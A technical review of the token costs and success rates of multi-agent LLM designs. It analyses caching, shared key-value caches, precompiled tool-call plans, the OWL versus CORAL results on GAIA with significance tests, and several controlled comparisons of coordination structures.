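Caching in the orchestrator makes its messages cheaper. Workers that use caching can also redo their work at lower cost, which helps wasteful workflows most. Developers should therefore measure costs with caching on and with realistic waiting times.

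**Shortening the history.** OpenAI notes that summarising or cutting earlier messages resets the cache from the first changed token. Suppose an orchestrator replaces a 100,000-token history with a 5,000-token summary, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Without caching, the summary pays for itself by the second call afterwards. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the summary pays for itself only by the fifth call, because rereading the old history was already cheap. A summary can still be worthwhile earlier if the context window is nearly full or irrelevant old messages are making the model's output worse.

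Two agents can share a cache only if they use the same model and their prompts start identically. Anthropic puts tool descriptions first in the prompt, then standing instructions, then messages. Workers with different tools, like OWL's, therefore have prompts that differ from the start and cannot share the cache even for a document they all read. For the same reason, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code cannot use its parent's cache, but a fork can because it starts with the same conversation.

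A cache entry becomes available only when the first response starts, so ten identical agents that start at the same moment could all cost full price. When a workflow in Claude Code starts several agents whose prompts begin with the same text, it holds back all but the first for up to five seconds so that the others can use the first agent's cache entry.

### What if agents could share the processed context?

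Sarker, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *[AAFLOW+] Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration*, extend this idea across several machines. If k agents each process the same context of length L, the time this takes is roughly

k · P(L) + D

where P(L) is the time to process the context and D is the time all the agents spend writing their outputs. Their system, AAFLOW+, processes the context once and gives each agent a copy of the key-value states:

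P(L) + F + D

where F is the time needed to make the copies. Leaving aside other overhead, the saving is (k − 1) · P(L) − F. It grows with the length of the context and the number of agents, and disappears if copying takes longer than processing the text again. On a slow connection of 10 gigabits per second, recomputing was the better choice for five of the eight context lengths tested. From 25 gigabits per second upwards, copying was always faster.

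Sarker and colleagues estimate that 16 agents need about 7.6 times less computing time with AAFLOW+ than with SGLang, a serving system that already reuses shared beginnings of text on one machine. They measured processing times on real hardware but calculated the multi-agent totals with a cost model. With one agent, the saving was already 3.9-fold because the test gave each agent eight branches of reasoning that started from the same text. Only part of the saving with 16 agents therefore comes from having more agents.

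The outputs were also only 64 tokens long, so reading accounts for most of the total. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that agents that write long reports or programs would save proportionally less. The approach suits several agents that use the same model to examine one long document. It would help less when an orchestrator directs specialised workers, because their contexts differ by design.

### Plans that run without a model

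A system can avoid using most of the tokens for a recurring task by planning it only once. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (Parmar, 2026) describes an engine in which an agent explores the available tools and writes a "blueprint", a file that lists the tool calls in order, with loops and parallel branches. A program then carries out the blueprint without calling a model. In Parmar's test, the program copied the state of a large group of servers into a database in about 42 seconds, with no errors.

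Parmar estimates 1,246,800 tokens for an agent that does this job itself. The engine needs 54,000 tokens for the design and about 150 for the request that starts each run. The number of runs at which the two costs are equal is

K* = C_design / (C_agent − C_exec) = 54,000 / (1,246,800 − 150) ≈ 0.04

The arithmetic is correct, and it implies that the engine saves tokens even if the task runs only once, provided the design takes far fewer tokens than the task. Parmar's formula includes the agent's exploration of the tools in the design total, but the estimate for that exploration is only 16,000 tokens and about eight tool calls. The blueprint covers 22 types of resource, so eight calls would probably leave many of them untried. An agent that has to work through the whole task once to learn how the tools respond would use as many tokens as an ordinary run before starting on the blueprint.

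The comparison also depends on how the agent would do the job unaided. The estimate of 1,246,800 tokens assumes about 2,041 steps, most using 600 tokens each, whereas Parmar's introduction describes the task as 60 to 100 or more tool calls. The table shows the effect of changing either assumption.

| Assumptions | One agent run | Design | K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parmar's estimates | 1,246,800 | 54,000 | 0.04 |
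| Exploration costs one full agent run | 1,246,800 | 1,284,800 | 1.03 |
| Agent needs 100 calls of 600 tokens | 60,000 | 54,000 | 0.90 |
| Both changes | 60,000 | 98,000 | 1.64 |

Parmar's formula for the agent includes rereading all earlier results at each step, but the token estimates leave this out and so understate the engine's advantage. With 100 results of 500 tokens each, rereading alone would add almost 2.5 million tokens to an agent run. The figure of 0.04 is therefore not reliable. However, the engine breaks even by the second run under all the assumptions in the table, so the exact break-even point hardly matters for a job that runs every day.

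This works only if the steps need no judgement. Parmar's blueprints cannot branch on a condition, so they could not handle a task that requires reading a web page about *Survivor* and deciding whether a birth date is credible. If a user asks a question only once, there are also no later runs to make up for the tokens used to design the blueprint.

Claude Code has a less extreme version. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that the model writes for a task and that users can run again. Reusing a script avoids planning the task again, but its subagents still call a model, so this reduces M and leaves most of W. Anthropic warns that running many subagents this way uses substantially more tokens.

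### The bill for a single agent

The baseline for all these designs is a single agent with the same model and tools. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that in the company's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It attributes the increase to agents duplicating context, exchanging messages to coordinate, and summarising results for handoffs. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the actual work.

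Anthropic does not list the tasks or say how many runs it measured, so the range is more useful as a warning than as a forecast for a particular system. Anthropic separately estimates that Claude Code's agent teams use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates plan before they act, which is roughly consistent with the range. Agents in those teams message one another directly. Anthropic says ordinary subagents use fewer tokens because they return only a summary to the main agent.

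A second agent can also save tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order and gets more than 2,000 tokens of order history but needs only 50 to 100 of them. If the agent makes ten more calls, it reads those 2,000 tokens ten times, for a total of 20,000. A subagent with 500 tokens of instructions (an invented figure) could read the history once and return 100 tokens, which the main agent would read ten times. The total would be 2,000 + 500 + 1,000 = 3,500 tokens.

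Caching shrinks this advantage. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the comparison becomes equivalent to about 4,300 against 2,700 ordinary input tokens, and the subagent's summary is an added expense at the output price. Delegating a lookup mainly to save money makes sense when the result is long and the main agent still has many calls to make.

### Cost per completed task

A cheap run that gives the wrong answer is not much of a saving. Cost per completed task corrects for this:

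cost per completed task = average tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

The average number of tokens per completed task has to include failed attempts, as well as the planning, checks and repairs in every attempt. A system that uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time averages 200,000 per completed task. One that uses 150,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time averages 187,500, so it uses fewer tokens per completed task even though each attempt uses more. Developers can make the same calculation in dollars to account for caching and the prices of different models.

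In the worked example, a workflow that never notices its failures always uses 200,000 tokens but succeeds only with probability 1 − p, so it uses 200,000 / (1 − p) tokens per completed task. If the orchestrator detects and repairs every failure, messaging uses fewer tokens per completed task than this workflow once p exceeds about 16%. The threshold is 20% when the workflow notices the failure and redoes everything.

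If a multi-agent system uses three times as many tokens per attempt as a single agent, it needs three times the success rate to use as few tokens per completed task. This is impossible when the single agent succeeds on more than a third of its attempts.

Such a system may still be worth using if the additional successes are valuable. Suppose a single agent uses 100,000 tokens and completes 60% of tasks, while a multi-agent system uses 300,000 and completes 80%. The system uses 200,000 more tokens on every task to complete another 20% of them, so each additional completed task costs

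(300,000 − 100,000) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 1,000,000 tokens

A million tokens may be reasonable for finding a serious fault in a contract but far too many for answering a trivia question.

The number of tokens per completed task can also be misleading on its own. A system that uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds on only the easiest fifth of tasks uses 100,000 tokens per completed task, fewer than any system above, yet it leaves four fifths of the tasks undone. Running it again may not help if those tasks are too hard for it. The measure also excludes the harm from a wrong answer that someone acts on. It should be reported alongside the success rate.

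## A direct comparison on the GAIA benchmark

In January 2026, Ren and colleagues published an experiment measuring both success rates and token use for OWL and CORAL's system on the same questions. CORAL's system solved 14 more tasks than OWL when the workers ran on a weaker model. Messaging may have caused that lead, but it could also be due to chance or to other differences between the systems.

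### The questions and the current scores

GAIA's questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) describes 466 of them, written by people and sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools a person needed. Researchers usually test on the public validation set of 165 questions.

| Level | Validation tasks | Typical demands | Example |
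|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | At most one tool and five steps | Find how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne |
| 2 | 86 | Several tools, about five to ten steps | Work out from a photo of an ice cream tub how far its butterfat content is from the US standard |
| 3 | 26 | Any number of tools and steps | Identify an astronaut in a NASA picture, then find who in his astronaut group spent the least time in space, and how long |

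Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, and a program checks for a nearly exact match. There is no partial credit, and the steps that led to the answer don't count. Correcting an error partway through therefore raises a system's score only if it changes the final answer.

In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. On the 300 questions with private answers, the best score on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* is now 93.36%, reached by a CustomGPT.ai system in June 2026. Hugging Face has closed its validation-set leaderboard as "no longer informative". In Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, which uses the same set, the highest score among agents with models released up to August 2025 was 64.85%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, which also measures agents' consistency across repeated runs, lists a score of 79.2%. Repeating the experiment with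 today's strongest models might reveal little, because the scores of two systems that solve nearly every question can differ only slightly.

The validation answers are public, so an agent that searches the web might find them. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) checked for such leaks in 803 logged runs of Leni, a commercial business assistant. In 25 runs, the log contained the address of a page known to carry GAIA material, usually as a search result that the agent never opened. OWL and CORAL's system have the same search tools as each other, so leaked answers would probably raise both scores.

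### Design and results

Ren and colleagues gave both systems the same three worker roles and the same models. They set the temperature to 0 to minimize randomness in the models' choice of each token. They ran each system once on the 165 tasks in each setting. OWL could replan up to three times per task, and CORAL's system had to submit an answer within 30 minutes.

In one setting, every agent ran on Grok 4.1 Fast. In the other, the three workers ran on the weaker GPT 4.1 Mini while the agents that planned and coordinated stayed on Grok.

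| Workers' model | OWL | CORAL's system |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 106 (64.24%) | 106 (64.24%) |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 91 (55.15%) | 105 (63.64%) |

With weaker workers, OWL solved 15 fewer tasks and CORAL's system only one fewer. The paper's abstract reports the second row but omits the tie.

With Grok throughout, OWL did better on level 1 and CORAL's system did better on level 2. This fits the idea that an orchestrator is most useful when a task has many steps, but small differences within a level are weak evidence. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) compared two configurations of one system on the 53 level 1 tasks. The version with more orchestration solved 27 and the simpler one solved 29. The version with more orchestration failed six tasks that the simpler one solved, and solved four that the simpler one failed.

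### Token use

Ren and colleagues describe the total token use of the two systems as nearly identical. CORAL's system used slightly more tokens on simple tasks and fewer on tasks that took over 0.6 million tokens. This is the pattern we would expect from the break-even example.

If both systems average T tokens per attempt with the weaker workers, OWL uses T / 0.5515 = 1.81T per completed task, and CORAL's system uses T / 0.6364 = 1.57T, or about 13% less. With Grok throughout, both systems use the same number of tokens per completed task if they average the same number per attempt.

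The 13% difference in token use may not mean a 13% difference in cost. The second setting uses two models with different prices, so two systems that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts if one uses the coordinating model more. CORAL's 30-minute limit also cuts off the longest runs, which tend to use the most tokens, while OWL's limit on replanning does not restrict how long each attempt takes. Some of CORAL's saving on tasks that use many tokens could come from the time limit. Running OWL with the same limit would test this.

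### Could chance explain the 14 tasks?

A standard test for a difference between two success rates computes

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tasks, and p̄ the success rate in both groups combined. Here

z = (0.6364 − 0.5515) / √(0.594 × 0.406 × 2/165) = 0.0848 / 0.0541 ≈ 1.57

The gap falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold of 1.96. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points in OWL's favour to 19 points in CORAL's.

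However, this test assumes that each system attempted its own random sample of tasks. Both attempted the same 165, so a paired test is more suitable. It uses only the tasks that exactly one system solved, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. CORAL's system must have solved 14 more of these than OWL did, but the number of such tasks can't be worked out from the totals. The probabilities below are from an exact two-sided test.

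| Solved only by OWL | Solved only by CORAL's system | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 24 | 2.4% |
| 15 | 29 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 34 | 8% |

So the gap passes the threshold if OWL solved at most 15 tasks that CORAL's system missed.

An earlier experiment suggests that it might. Ren, Forder and colleagues (2025) compared OWL with Anemoi, a different messaging system from the one tested in January but also built on Coral Protocol's toolkit. Anemoi solved 87 of the 165 tasks and OWL 72, with three attempts allowed per task. Treated as independent samples, these scores give a z of 1.65, which falls short of significance. But Anemoi alone solved 25 tasks and OWL alone solved 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time if the two systems were equally good. If the January systems overlapped to a similar degree, their result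 would also be significant, with a probability of about 3%. Checking this would require publishing their results for each task.

Running each setting only once also leaves uncertainty, because the same system can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times on 500 tasks, and the scores of identical runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. GAIA adds another source of variation because agents read live web pages (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2025).

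Even so, random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce a difference of 14 tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents, 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0. At that rate, about 19 of GAIA's 165 tasks would change. If each is equally likely to change in either direction, the net difference has a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4 tasks, so a difference of 14 is more than three standard deviations. Dastidar's repeated runs on level 1 also had stable totals, with 44, 43, 43 and 43 correct answers out of 53, although five tasks changed between the two closest runs.

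The lead with weaker workers is therefore probably real, but it could easily be several tasks smaller or larger. The claim that messaging helps weak workers more than strong ones has less support. It rests on the difference between a lead of 14 tasks and a lead of zero, both noisy. Treating all four runs as independent gives a z of about 1.1 for that difference.

### Checking as a rival explanation

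Even if CORAL's lead is real, something other than messaging could have caused it. In the second setting, CORAL's strong orchestrator read every reply from a weak worker and had instructions to monitor the task and confirm the answer. OWL's workers marked their own subtasks as done or failed, so GPT 4.1 Mini was judging its own work. CORAL therefore added both a strong reviewer and free messaging, and the reviewer alone might account for the gain. A verification step in OWL would probably have caught the errors in the published logs too.

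How good would the reviewer have to be? Dastidar gives a formula that helps to estimate this. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a checker catches a fraction c of the errors and repairs a fraction r of those it catches. If it never damages correct work, the probability that a step ends up correct is

p′ = p + (1 − p)cr

and a task with n steps succeeds with probability (p′)ⁿ.

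For a task with three steps, OWL's success rate of 55.15% corresponds to p = 0.820, and CORAL's 63.64% to p′ = 0.860. Solving for cr gives

cr = (0.860 − 0.820) / (1 − 0.820) ≈ 0.22

The reviewer would need to catch and repair about 22% of faulty steps to produce the entire gap. This figure varies little with the number of steps, from 19% for one step to 24% for very many. Dastidar measured c = 0.20 and r = 0.75 for an automatic spreadsheet checker, so cr was 0.15. An orchestrator that did somewhat better than that checker would produce the entire gap.

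By the same calculation, a reviewer with cr = 0.22 should have raised the score from 64% to about 71% when Grok was used throughout, yet the systems tied. This explanation therefore requires Grok to be much worse at finding errors in the work of another copy of Grok than in the work of GPT 4.1 Mini. There is some evidence that models have this kind of weakness. When Dastidar replaced the spreadsheet checker, a small model trained for the job, with the model that had written the spreadsheet, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This was a single run, and the original checker was both specialised and independent, so the loss of either property could explain the drop.

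Dastidar's own GAIA result is evidence against checking as the main cause. Leni solved 75.2% of the validation tasks, and Dastidar attributes only about one percentage point of that to verification and much more to planning and choosing a suitable model for each step. These are rough internal estimates, though. Leni also used strong models for its difficult steps, so a reviewer had fewer errors to repair than it would with GPT 4.1 Mini.

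It is also hard to attribute Anemoi's results to a strong reviewer watching weak workers, because its planner ran on GPT-4.1-mini and its workers on the stronger GPT-4o. But Anemoi had a critique agent that evaluated every result, and its agents voted on the final answer. OWL had neither, so this comparison also mixes the effects of messaging and checking.

In one logged task, Anemoi did better than OWL because an agent suggested giving the work to a different agent, not because one caught a bad result. The question asked how many edits the Wikipedia article on antidisestablishmentarianism had received by June 2023. The web agent in each system reported that it could not count them, and OWL's suggested using Wikipedia's API. OWL replanned, but its coordinator gave the new subtask to the web agent again, which reached its browsing limit. In Anemoi, another agent proposed that the coding agent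 query the API, and the coding agent returned the correct count of 2,732.

Both systems had detected the failure, so an extra verifier would have made no difference. Anemoi succeeded because its agents acted on the reason for the failure. A workflow could do the same if engineers added a rule that passes the worker's explanation to the coordinator and has it consider a different worker. Ren, Forder and colleagues attribute 13 of Anemoi's 25 additional successes to such collaboration, two to less redundant context and ten to chance. They assigned these causes after seeing which system had won.

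### The missing comparisons

Separating these explanations requires versions of OWL and CORAL's system that differ in one respect at a time.

In a version of OWL with a verifier, a Grok agent would compare the worker's reply with the request after every subtask and could reject it. The rest of OWL would stay the same. If this version solved about 105 tasks with GPT 4.1 Mini as its workers, checking would explain the gap, and free messaging would have added little to the score. If it still solved only about 91, the case for messaging would be much stronger.

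Testing a version of OWL that saves verified results and keeps them when it replans would show how much of CORAL's token saving on long tasks comes from not repeating finished subtasks.

Testing one Grok agent with all the workers' tools would show whether either system needed several agents. Princeton HAL lists a general-purpose agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64.24%, the same score that both systems got with Grok. That agent used a different model and different tools, so the match could be a coincidence. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on GAIA, in which every system used GPT-4.1 and three of six multi-agent designs scored below a single agent.

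CORAL's workers could not message one another, so its experiment did not test whether direct contact between them helps. Anemoi allowed this, but used other models and additional agents. *Coral outperforms SOTA LLMs with SLMs using horizontal scaling paradigm*, a promotional page from Coral Protocol, reports 60.0% for nine agents that could message one another, seven of them running on GPT-4.1 mini. They solved 99 tasks, six fewer than CORAL's system with a Grok orchestrator. The nine agents included a critique agent and used different tools, so this small gap doesn't show whether a mesh, where agents message one another directly, is better than a star.

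Anemoi also had communication delays, which a mesh can make worse. On a question about crocodiles in Florida, the web agent was busy searching and did not answer messages. The planner, the critique agent and the answer-finding agent each asked it for updates, but the extra channels did not get them the missing data any sooner, and the team eventually gave up. Delays of this kind caused about seven of the 68 errors that Ren, Forder and colleagues analysed.

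The developers of the messaging toolkit ran both experiments, and Coral Protocol funded the Anemoi study. The developers took some care to be fair to OWL, for example by raising its replanning limit, but developers usually know how to get the best out of their own system, and small prompt choices can affect a score. An outside group could repeat the January experiment from the public code. On Princeton HAL's leaderboard, a full run over the 165 tasks cost between $5 and $1,686 depending on the agent and model, so the group could afford several runs of each design with inexpensive models.

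## Other controlled comparisons of coordination structures

OWL and CORAL's system differ in several ways, so readers cannot tell from their GAIA scores which difference mattered. Other researchers have compared more structures while keeping more of the system the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Fu and colleagues compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran five structures on prediction markets, and Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents a shared forum.

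### What a fair comparison keeps the same

If two designs differ in their tools, retrieved text or transcript length, nobody can tell whether a gain comes from better coordination or from more information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take this concern from a 2026 paper by Ruicheng Ao and colleagues. For example, if every agent may open ten web pages, a team of three may answer more questions than a single agent because it can read three times as much.

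To avoid this information confound, they gave every structure the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), prompt template and tools, which returned a market's details and price history. They turned off web search because its results vary between requests. They capped each call's output at 1,500 tokens but let the number of calls vary, since a pipeline passes along more text than agents working separately.

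Kim and colleagues instead aimed to give every design the same total token budget, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning. They asked whether a team is the best way to use that budget, while Nechepurenko and Shuvalov asked which structure makes the best use of the same information, regardless of cost. Fu and colleagues limited each agent run to 15 steps, plus 10 for searching, but let a design start as many runs as its procedure required.

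A team can still have an advantage over a single agent with the same information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the central decision-maker in Ao and colleagues' model has unlimited capacity. A real agent has a limited context window, so it might do better if workers read the long documents and report only what matters.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft

In the independent design that Kim and colleagues tested, three agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so it is a simple workflow with context concatenation. The centralised design is a star in which an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds, and it is the closest of the designs to CORAL's system. In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid design is the star with some messages between workers added.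 None of the four is a pipeline in which each step builds on the previous one, so the study has no close equivalent of OWL.

They ran these designs with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with three of the team designs. An increase from 34.9% to 63.1%, for example, appears as +80.8%.

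| Benchmark | Single agent | Separate agents | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
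| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make a given item from the materials in its inventory. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. In the star structure, one worker researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and a third did the crafting. Only the third worker's job was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The other two used part of the budget and created messages for the team to read.

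Agents can work on different parts of a financial analysis at the same time. In one example about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, following one lead after another, and its research was too narrow. In the star structure, one worker took news and regulation, another took the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

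In the financial comparison, separate agents that exchanged no messages raised the success rate from 34.9% to about 55%, and the star structure raised it to 63.1%. Although this result is often given as a reason to favour messaging, running several agents and joining their outputs achieved about 20 of the star's 28 percentage points of improvement.

The contrast with PlanCraft suggests that teams suit tasks with independent parts. The logged examples make this plausible, but Kim and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results. Their domain complexity score, which runs from 0 to 1, barely differs between financial analysis (0.407), the best case for teams, and PlanCraft (0.419), the worst. The star in PlanCraft also split a task that didn't need splitting, and an orchestrator that used direct dispatch, as CORAL's sometimes does, might have avoided much of the loss.

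Across all six benchmarks, the single agent averaged 45.5%, the star 43.9% and the debate 46.1%. These averages combine large gains and losses on individual benchmarks, so they are a poor guide for any particular task.

### Weak workers under a strong orchestrator

CORAL's system solved only one fewer GAIA task when its workers used a weaker model. Kim and colleagues tested similar mixtures of stronger and weaker models in a star topology on BrowseComp-Plus, with less encouraging results.

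| Strong and weak model | All strong | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

With the OpenAI and Google models, a strong orchestrator did not make up for weak workers. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better in all three families, although the gaps of two to five points on 100 questions could be due to chance. The paper gives a second figure of 32% for the all-strong Claude team, so it is unclear whether either Claude mixture beat that team. CORAL's result may depend on its particular models, tools or tasks, so developers should not assume they can save money on workers this way.

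### Can a formula choose the design?

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a system's success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent score, and measures of coordination such as overhead. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula explained a little over a third of the variation in success rate (R² = 0.373).

Very little of this comes from coordination. A simpler formula with only model capability, tools and agents had an R² of 0.360. The full formula used 16 more parameters and raised R² by 0.013, which is much smaller than the standard deviation of its R² across the groups of held-out combinations (0.170). The full formula also did worst of the four versions compared on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

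The paper also reports that the formula picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations. The formula did worse with newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would perform best for each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They report that the rule holds for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Comparing the single agent with the best of the four teams in each model's results gives the same figure.

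That comparison favours the rule, because chance alone would produce part of the pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so a single agent can easily have a lucky or unlucky run. At least one of four teams will probably beat an agent that had an unlucky run, and probably none will beat one that had a lucky run.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. One coefficient remains significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks, but it shows that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The coefficient that tests the rule, which combines the single-agent score with the number of agents, has a p-value of 0.105 after the correction. It is reasonable to expect less benefit when there is less room for improvement, but 45% is not an established threshold. A low single-agent score does not guarantee a gain either. The single agent scored almost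 the same on Terminal-Bench as on Finance Agent, but the star helped only on Finance Agent.

### What the overhead percentages count

Kim and colleagues give overheads of 58%, 263%, 285% and 515% for their four teams. The text describes these in one place as exchanges of messages and in another as token budgets. The numbers match the extra turns:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

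For the star, the overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%. These percentages cannot measure the number of messages, because the separate agents sent none and still had an overhead of 58%.

| Design | Turns per task | Overhead in turns | Messages per turn | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Separate agents | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| Debate | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 10.7 |
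| Star | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 10.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 10.6 |

The last column is the number of turns multiplied by messages per turn. All three messaging designs sent about eleven messages per task, so the hybrid's additional turns did not add messages.

It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. The paper states that every design had the same reasoning budget, with a mean of 4,800 tokens per trial. But it lists 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the star, with nearly equal success rates, which implies that the star used about three times as many tokens. The settings also allow a single agent 10 iterations per task and the star's workers up to 45 in total. The designs may have shared a limit that some did not reach, or the match may cover only some of the tokens. Either way, 4,800 tokens is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that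 agents use on a GAIA task, so these results may not hold for long tasks.

### Do errors multiply in a team?

The same study gives an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the star. The first figure cannot mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent failed on more than half of the tasks.

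Kim and colleagues estimate these trace-level factors from the tokens in the records of each run. The factors represent the extra work that coordination failures cause. The paper also defines a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Using the averages over the six benchmarks, this factor is about 1.14 for separate agents and 1.03 for the star.

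The trace-level factor did not significantly predict success once the formula included the other measures. Still, the types of error somewhat support the idea that an orchestrator helps by checking. Agents working alone failed to use an earlier fact they needed in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% in the star. Misread messages and other coordination failures occurred at rates of 1.8% in the star and 12.4% in the hybrid, which suggests that letting workers message one another caused additional problems.

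The figure of 17.2 supports only a narrow conclusion about workflows, because the aggregator joined the three outputs without checking them and any mistake went straight into the result. A workflow with a vote or a verification step might do much better, but the study did not include one.

### Six fixed designs against one agent

Fu and colleagues rebuilt six published designs on a common framework, BenchAgent, and ran each design three times using GPT-4.1. The 3,302 tasks came from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming and following instructions.

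| Design | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | Generates agents with varied prompts and combines their answers | 79.70% | 30,037 | 37,700 |
| Single agent | One controller with tools | 76.65% | 23,713 | 30,900 |
| ChatEval | Three experts discuss for two rounds | 74.94% | 103,023 | 137,500 |
| LLM-Debate | Two identical agents debate for three rounds | 74.69% | 32,987 | 44,200 |
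| Jarvis | Plans, assigns, executes and combines subtasks | 69.32% | 8,654 | 12,500 |
| CAMEL | One agent instructs another for up to three rounds | 68.59% | 7,725 | 11,300 |
| AutoGen | An agent and a critic take turns for up to five rounds | 67.89% | 11,635 | 17,100 |

All six are closer to workflows or scheduled debates than to agent-to-agent systems, because the procedure fixes who contributes at each stage. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that choose their own recipients. The single-agent baseline can also get help with web research from a search helper.

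Five designs scored below the single agent in every run. EvoAgent scored about three points above the single agent, but nearly two of those points came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH. ChatEval used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent and had lower accuracy overall. It scored 85.33% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, compared with 63.08% for the single agent, but only 4.44% on the competition mathematics benchmark AIME, where the single agent scored 48.89%.

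Jarvis used about a third as many tokens as the single agent, and its cost per completed task was well under half as high. Replacing Jarvis with the single agent would use about 205,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer. A developer who can tolerate more errors might reasonably prefer Jarvis.

On GAIA, Jarvis was both cheaper and more accurate. In a single run, it solved 77 of the 165 tasks (46.67%) with an average of 332,286 tokens. The single agent solved 62 (37.58%) with 459,653. The cost per completed task was

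332,286 / 0.4667 ≈ 712,000 tokens for Jarvis

459,653 / 0.3758 ≈ 1,223,000 tokens for the single agent

This is the most favourable result for a staged workflow in these studies, plausibly because GAIA questions often have several separate steps. The surviving records include only one model call per task for Jarvis and omit its tool use, so readers cannot tell from them which stage helped.

Jarvis's lead of 15 tasks is about as large as CORAL's lead over OWL and could just as easily be due to chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a z of 1.67, below the usual threshold for significance. The lead also reversed when Fu and colleagues ran GAIA on another model, Qwen3-32B. The single agent solved 30.91% of tasks and Jarvis 26.06%, and the other five designs also scored below the single agent. Jarvis still used slightly fewer tokens per completed task than the single agent,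 about 820,000 against 871,000.

### Five structures with the same information

The prediction markets that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used asked whether particular events would happen. Each structure had to give a probability p, and its score was the average of

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

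| Structure | Brier score | Tokens per market | Compared with separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three stages | 0.153 | 55,253 | 3.6 times |
| Separate agents, with averaged forecasts | 0.159 | 15,362 | 1 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | 3.2 times |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | 2.3 times |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | 1.0 times |

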